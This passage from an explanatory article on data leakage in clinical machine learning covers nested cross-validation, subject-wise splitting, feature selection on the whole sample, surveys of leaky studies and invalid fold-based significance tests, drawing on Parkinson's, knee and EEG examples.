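As a formula, with B repetitions:

corrected accuracy = (1/B) × Σᵦ (accuracy of configuration jᵦ on the patients left out of draw b)

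where jᵦ is the winner on draw b. The patients who provide the score in each draw had no part in choosing that winner, much as in nested cross-validation. The separation is looser, though, because their recordings helped train the networks that made the other patients' predictions.

Tsamardinos and colleagues simulated 20 to 1,000 cases and 50 to 2,000 configurations. Flat cross-validation overestimated accuracy by up to 17 points, while nested cross-validation was almost unbiased. Their correction gave estimates that were 1.3 points lower than nested cross-validation on average and 3.4 points lower at worst, with 20 cases. Its estimates are probably low because each winning configuration is chosen using only about two thirds of the patients. On nine real datasets, the correction's bias was also small and its estimates were mostly too low, though on two of the datasets they were sometimes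 too high.

Paraschakis, Castellani and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML*, tested the method's uncertainty intervals. They tried 766 configurations on samples of 50 cases from each of five datasets, 100 times per dataset. Each interval gives a lower limit that the model's true AUC should exceed 95% of the time. With the bootstrap correction, the true AUC was above the limit in 93% to 97% of the trials. When they resampled only the best configuration's predictions, ignoring the search that selected it, the true AUC was above the limit in 28% to 44% of the trials.

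These intervals were wide. On four of the five datasets, the lower limit was on average 0.13 to 0.24 below the true AUC, so a model with a true AUC of 0.80 might have a lower limit of about 0.6. The correction removes the bias from the search, but 50 cases are still too few to estimate a model's performance precisely.

The method also works only if the stored predictions are free of leakage, because resampling them can't undo a leak from early stopping on the test person or from selecting features on the whole sample. Researchers should also resample whole patients rather than windows. Paraschakis and colleagues add that the method is valid only when researchers fix the list of configurations in advance. It is unclear how well it works with an adaptive search such as Bayesian optimisation.

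### Fixed settings, or more computers

A team can also avoid the problem by not tuning at all, which Cawley and Talbot recommend for very small datasets. They prefer a Bayesian model that averages over plausible hyperparameter values instead of picking one, but they also suggest methods such as random forest, which need little tuning. A team using a neural network can keep default or published settings, and LOSO on 30 patients then takes only 30 training runs.

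The fixed settings may suit the data badly. Calle, Bates and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of nested cross-validation, automated hyperparameter optimization, high-performance computing*, trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and to identify tissue types in kidney scans. They picked nine configurations at random from 648 combinations of network type, learning rate, batch size and other settings. The best one scored 7 to 10 points above the average on the X-rays and 2 to 5 points above it on the kidney scans. These are inner validation scores, so luck accounts for some of the gap, and a sensible default would probably do better than an average random pick.

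Saving time is a weaker reason to skip nested cross-validation than it used to be, even for deep networks. For the kidney scans, Calle and colleagues used ten folds, one per kidney, which takes 90 training runs per configuration in the inner loops. One configuration took 21.9 hours on a single graphics processor, 5.4 hours on four of the same type and 1.6 hours on eight faster ones. All nine configurations would take about eight days on the single processor or 14 hours on the eight faster ones. The 4,080 training runs of the invented study would take about three days on those eight.

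Some simpler models have shortcuts that need no extra training. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (Cao and Stringer, 2026) does the whole calculation from a single model fit for methods such as ridge regression. However, the paper uses "nested cross-validation" to mean a procedure that puts an uncertainty interval around the error of a given model. This procedure doesn't choose hyperparameters, so a study that uses it could still report a score with tuning leakage.

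## Three Parkinson's datasets, and how often leaks are found in published studies

A study can tune its model correctly and still report an inflated score if the researchers split one person's recordings between the training and test data, or choose features using everyone's diagnoses. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, measured both errors on three public Parkinson's datasets. They tuned inside the training folds in every analysis, so their results show how much these two errors can inflate scores without tuning leakage, but don't measure the effect of tuning leakage itself.

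- The voice data contain 195 recordings from 32 people, 24 of them with Parkinson's disease.
- The telemonitoring data contain 5,875 voice recordings that 42 patients made at home, about 140 each. The model predicts a patient's score on a standard scale of symptom severity.
- The blood data contain one sample from each of 59 people, 40 of them with Parkinson's disease. In each sample, 22,277 probes measure the activity of genes.

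The main model was an elastic net, the penalised linear model used in the stroke study.

### Recordings from the same person

For the voice data, Datta and Miranda Soberanis calculated the AUROC (another abbreviation for the AUC) over recordings rather than people. It was 0.892 when they split the data by recording and 0.780 when they split it by person.

The two analyses differed in more than the split. The record-wise version trained on 70% of the recordings and treated all errors alike, while the subject-wise version trained on about 80% and gave extra weight to the smaller class. They therefore ran a cleaner comparison, with five folds, ten repeats and the same weighting for both splits. The AUC was 0.892 when they split by recording and 0.693 when they split by person. Changing the split alone therefore lowered the AUC by 0.20 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.33), nearly twice the drop in the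 headline figures.

They calculated these two scores by pooling the predictions from all folds, because a test fold of six or seven people contains only one or two of the eight healthy participants. Averaging the AUCs of the separate folds instead gave 0.899 and 0.723, and the interval for the difference then included zero.

The subject-wise score may be slightly too low. Datta and Miranda Soberanis don't say whether the inner folds used for tuning kept each person's recordings together. If the folds split them up, the search would have favoured settings that suit voices already in the training data, as in the faulty nested designs described earlier.

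Splitting the telemonitoring data by person lowered R² from 0.105 to −0.037. The model's average error on new patients was 9.12 points on the severity scale, compared with 8.91 for always predicting the training average.

Datta and Miranda Soberanis conclude that the record-wise model had mostly learned who each patient was. Their evidence is that the predictions depended mainly on age, which differs between patients but hardly changes between recordings of the same patient. However, they calculated the influence of age in the subject-wise model, so this supports their conclusion about the record-wise model only indirectly.

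They also rule out the linear model's simplicity as the cause of the drops. A random forest tested on new people reached an AUC of 0.829 on the voice data, still below 0.892, and an R² of −0.483 on the telemonitoring data. But they didn't run the random forest with the record-wise split. Because it can memorise individuals much better than a linear model, its record-wise scores would probably have been higher than the elastic net's and its drops larger.

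### Hops from the same knee patient

A study of knee patients supports this expectation. Karbalaie, Abtahi and Häger (2026), in *Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data*, analysed 623 side hops by 72 people who had had surgery to reconstruct a knee ligament. Ten classifiers used ten features of each hop to predict whether the person was afraid of another injury, and half of the people were.

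| Classifier | Ten folds, split by hop | Leave one participant out, default settings | Nested, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra trees | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Random forest | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

These figures are accuracies over all hops. Splitting by hop raised the accuracy of extra trees, a close relative of the random forest, by 25 points, but that of logistic regression by only 6. Nearest neighbours gained 22 points, probably because the hops most similar to a test hop were usually by the same person.

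The last two columns don't test tuning leakage, because Karbalaie and colleagues tuned only in the nested design and used default settings, which can't leak, everywhere else. The close agreement between the columns shows that tuning barely changed the accuracy on new people. It doesn't show what accuracy they would have reported if they had tuned on all 72 participants and then scored the same 72.

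### Choosing gene probes with everyone's diagnoses

Each person in the blood data supplied a single sample, so the record-wise leak can't occur. A leak can still occur when researchers reduce the 22,277 probes to a manageable number. Datta and Miranda Soberanis compared two ways of doing this. One ranks the probes by how strongly their activity differs between patients and controls, using a t-statistic (the difference between the group averages divided by its standard error). The other ranks them by how much their activity varies across all the samples (the variance), without using the diagnoses.

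They applied each method either to all 59 people before cross-validation or separately inside each training fold. The table shows the resulting AUCs.

| Probes ranked by | Probes kept | Model | Chosen on all 59 people | Chosen inside the training folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between diagnoses | 50 | Elastic net | 0.998 | 0.711 |
| Difference between diagnoses | 50 | Random forest | 0.963 | 0.747 |
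| Difference between diagnoses | 1,000 | Elastic net | 0.997 | 0.797 |
| Variance | 50 | Elastic net | 0.502 | 0.518 |
| Variance | 1,000 | Elastic net | 0.485 | 0.483 |

Ranking features by diagnosis on the whole sample made a moderate classifier look almost perfect. The same error, with more candidate features, led to the retraction of the brain-scan study. In simulations by Vabalas and colleagues, it inflated accuracy more than tuning on all subjects did.

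A rough calculation shows why the diagnoses matter so much. Suppose none of the probes had anything to do with Parkinson's disease. With so many probes to choose from, the 50 with the largest differences between the groups would still differ by at least three standard errors, which is about 0.85 standard deviations with 40 patients and 19 controls. The people who will later be tested helped to produce these differences, so the test folds show them too. If the probes were independent, a classifier that added up these 50 differences would separate the two groups almost perfectly without any real signal.

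Ranking probes by variance can't produce this effect. Shuffling the 59 diagnoses wouldn't change any probe's variance, so the ranking contains no information about which test person is ill. The feature extraction in the stroke study was safe for the same reason.

The experiment is weaker evidence that label-free filters are safe than the table suggests, and the argument from shuffling is a better reason to trust them. The elastic net performed at chance on the variance-ranked probes, and when Datta and Miranda Soberanis fitted it to the whole dataset with 1,000 of them, the penalty shrank every weight to zero. A model with no weights predicts the same thing for everyone, so it would show no inflation even if the filter leaked. A random forest would have been a better test, because it reached an AUC of 0.844 with 1,000 probes ranked by variance inside the folds.

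Ranking by diagnosis inside the training folds raised the elastic net from chance to between 0.71 and 0.80. Steps that use the diagnoses are therefore worth keeping, as long as every one is repeated within each training fold.

Karbalaie and colleagues broke this rule in the hop study. Before any cross-validation, they ranked 624 features with a classifier trained on pooled data and chose ten. The ranking used the fear ratings of people they later tested, so every accuracy in their table may be inflated. They argue that no information from the test folds could have influenced the ten features because they fixed the list in advance. Fixing the list made the comparison between splitting schemes fair, but it did not prevent this leak.

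The inflation could be large. If the 624 features were independent noise and the researchers kept the ten that differed most between 36 fearful and 36 unafraid people, the calculation used for the blood probes would give an accuracy of about 80%. The actual effect is probably smaller, because real features are correlated and the researchers ranked them differently. Still, an accuracy of 66% on new participants is weak evidence that fear can be detected from the hops at all.

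### A signal that nesting cannot remove

Even the lower scores for the blood data may not come entirely from the disease. The file names suggest that the original team recruited participants in two waves. One wave had 18 patients and 18 controls, and the other had 22 patients and a single control. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising which wave a participant came from.

Datta and Miranda Soberanis tested this among the patients only, where the wave can't be a proxy for the diagnosis. Gene activity predicted a patient's wave with an AUC of 0.906, so the waves differ in some technical or recruitment-related way. They then classified diagnoses within the balanced wave and got an AUC of 0.838, close to the full-sample result. This suggests that a real signal remains, although the interval for that AUC ran from 0.63 to 1.00.

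No form of cross-validation on these 59 people would have exposed the problem, because both waves appear in the training data and in the test data. Finding it required a separate check or new patients from elsewhere.

### How many published studies leak

Several groups have reviewed published studies to see how common such errors are. Most looked at how researchers split the data, which a methods section usually describes.

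Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, examined 63 papers that used deep networks to identify neurological or psychiatric conditions from EEG. Only 17 (27%) clearly kept each person's data on one side of the split. According to their table, 39 papers split the data by segment, three used both methods in different analyses, and four were unclear.

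The figure of 39 is probably somewhat too high. Brookshire and colleagues counted a paper as splitting by segment if it described cutting the recordings into segments but didn't mention keeping subjects together. Some of these studies may have kept them together without reporting it. The count also includes studies that trained a separate model for each patient, which is legitimate if a clinic will use the model only on that patient. The search was also not exhaustive, so 27% is a rough guide to the field.

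They also measured the effect on a network trained to distinguish 49 people with Alzheimer's dementia from 49 people with memory complaints but no measurable impairment. Accuracy was 99.8% when they split the data by segment and 53.0% when they split it by person. They reused a published network without tuning it and trained for a fixed 70 epochs, so neither tuning nor early stopping contributed to the gap. For seizure detection, where each person's data includes both classes, accuracy fell less, from 79.1% to 65.1%.

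*Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG*, a 2026 study of 121 children, also found that conventional classifiers lost more than 24 points of accuracy when the researchers split the data by child. According to Tougui and colleagues, an earlier review by Saeb and colleagues found that 45% of 62 studies used record-wise cross-validation.

Wen and colleagues (2020) reviewed convolutional networks that identify Alzheimer's disease from MRI and found that more than half of the papers may have had a leak. One cause they list is the lack of an independent test set, which arises when researchers choose hyperparameters on the same people they use to measure accuracy. Their overall figure combines this with other errors, such as dividing images of one person's brain between training and test data, so it doesn't show how common tuning leakage is on its own.

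In *Computer-assisted analysis of routine EEG to identify hidden biomarkers of epilepsy* (2023), Lemoine, Neves Briard and colleagues checked more steps of the analysis. Of 37 studies that tried to diagnose epilepsy from routine EEG, only eight had at least one analysis without a leak. Fifteen studies selected features, and all 15 leaked data at that step. Ten had no separate test of any kind. Lemoine and colleagues also list hyperparameter tuning on test data as a leak, but they don't count the studies that did it.

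In the broadest survey, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected 22 earlier papers that had found errors in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 studies. By May 2024, their list had grown to 41 papers, 30 fields and 648 affected studies, according to Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*.

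These totals are lower bounds, not rates. Kapoor and Narayanan included only fields in which someone had already looked for errors, and most of those reviewers had read the papers without checking the code. The medical reviews on the list show how much the share can vary:

| Field, as listed | Studies reviewed | Studies with errors | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroimaging, 2021 | 122 | 18 | Related data in training and test sets |
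| Radiology, 2021 | 62 | 16 | No separate test set, duplicates, unrepresentative samples |
| Clinical epidemiology, 2019 | 71 | 48 | Feature selection on all data |
| Radiology, 2022 | 50 | 39 | Several, including feature selection on all data |
| Medicine, 2021 | 24 | 21 | Feature selection on all data, related data, unrepresentative samples |

The shares run from 15% to 88%, partly because the reviewers looked for different errors. An average of them would have no clear meaning.

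Kapoor and Narayanan sort leaks into eight types, none specific to hyperparameters. Tuning on all subjects would fall under their general heading for poor separation of training and test data. The closest type is having no test set, but a LOSO study that tuned this way does have test subjects, so a reviewer could easily miss the leak.

### Why tuning leakage is rarely counted

Tuning leakage is harder to count than a faulty split, because researchers often don't report how they tuned. Lemoine and colleagues found that tuning was missing or poorly described in 16 of the 37 studies they reviewed, making it one of the two most common gaps. A reviewer can classify the split if a paper says the team used LOSO, but if it gives a learning rate of 0.001 without explanation, the reviewer can't tell whether the team took it from an earlier study or tried 20 values on all the patients.

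The lack of counts therefore doesn't mean that tuning leakage is rare. *Deep learning approaches for EEG-based healthcare applications*, a 2026 review, lists tuning on test data among four common sources of leakage in EEG research. The 17 papers that Brookshire and colleagues classed as splitting correctly could also have tuning leakage, since they were checked only for how they split the data.

### What to look for in a methods section

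A reader can still detect many cases from the text. The most useful things to check are:

- **The origin of the settings.** If the researchers ran a search, they should say whose data they used and whether they repeated the search for each test fold.
- **A single set of "optimal" values.** If a paper has a table with one best learning rate and one best dropout rate next to a LOSO accuracy, the researchers may have searched once on everyone. They may also have found these values in a final search after nested scoring, so the text has to make the order clear.
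- **The stopping rule.** If a network used early stopping inside LOSO, the paper should identify the people whose data decided when to stop.
- **Anything done "before cross-validation".** The question is whether the step used the diagnoses of people who were later scored, as in the hop study.
- **The number of people in each class.** The voice data, for example, have 195 recordings but only eight healthy people.

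Reading a paper is sometimes not enough to find a leak. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined 12 papers on predicting civil war whose authors had shared their code and data. They found leaks in four, the same four that claimed complex models were better than logistic regression. None of these errors could have been found from the text alone. The code and data for clinical studies are often unavailable, so a clear methods section makes a leak less likely but can't rule it out.

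### Reporting guidelines

The main guideline for papers on clinical prediction models is TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024. It requires authors to describe how they validated the model internally and all the steps of building it, including any hyperparameter tuning, which small studies often don't report.

Disclosing a flawed design lets readers see the problem but doesn't correct it. Karbalaie and colleagues completed the TRIPOD+AI checklist and described their feature ranking openly, but they still ranked the features using pooled data.

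Reviewers use PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, to judge the quality and risk of bias of prediction studies, in both model development and evaluation. Its predecessor, PROBAST, already included a question about whether the researchers had accounted for overfitting and optimistic performance estimates. Researchers who tune on all their patients and report the best score have not done so.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose a "model info sheet" of 21 questions, in which researchers must argue that the test data did not leak into any stage of preparation, modelling or evaluation. Honest answers would reveal a hyperparameter search on all subjects. They acknowledge that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data. Princeton University's *REFORMS* is a more general checklist for machine learning in science, which 19 researchers from several disciplines agreed on.

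### Significance tests across folds

Papers that compare several models often add a p-value, and the test behind it is often invalid. In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 210 studies from high-impact journals in which researchers used fold scores to test whether one model was better than another. In 204 of them (97%), the researchers used a test that wrongly treats the folds as independent, such as an ordinary paired t-test.

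The overlap between training sets breaks this assumption, as it does for the binomial test. In simulations by Zeng and colleagues, a single run of ten-fold cross-validation led the fold-based tests to find a difference where none existed 19% of the time on average, instead of the intended 5%. When they repeated the cross-validation, the rate rose towards 100%, because the tests use every repeated score as if it were new evidence.

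Datta and Miranda Soberanis used a corrected t-test that allows for the overlap. With J fold scores, the ordinary test multiplies the variance of the scores by 1/J, and the corrected test multiplies it by 1/J plus the ratio of test cases to training cases. For five folds repeated ten times, J is 50 and the ratio is 1/4, so the factor rises from 0.02 to 0.27 and the standard error becomes 3.7 times as large. A difference between two models that is clearly significant in the ordinary test can easily lose significance after this correction.
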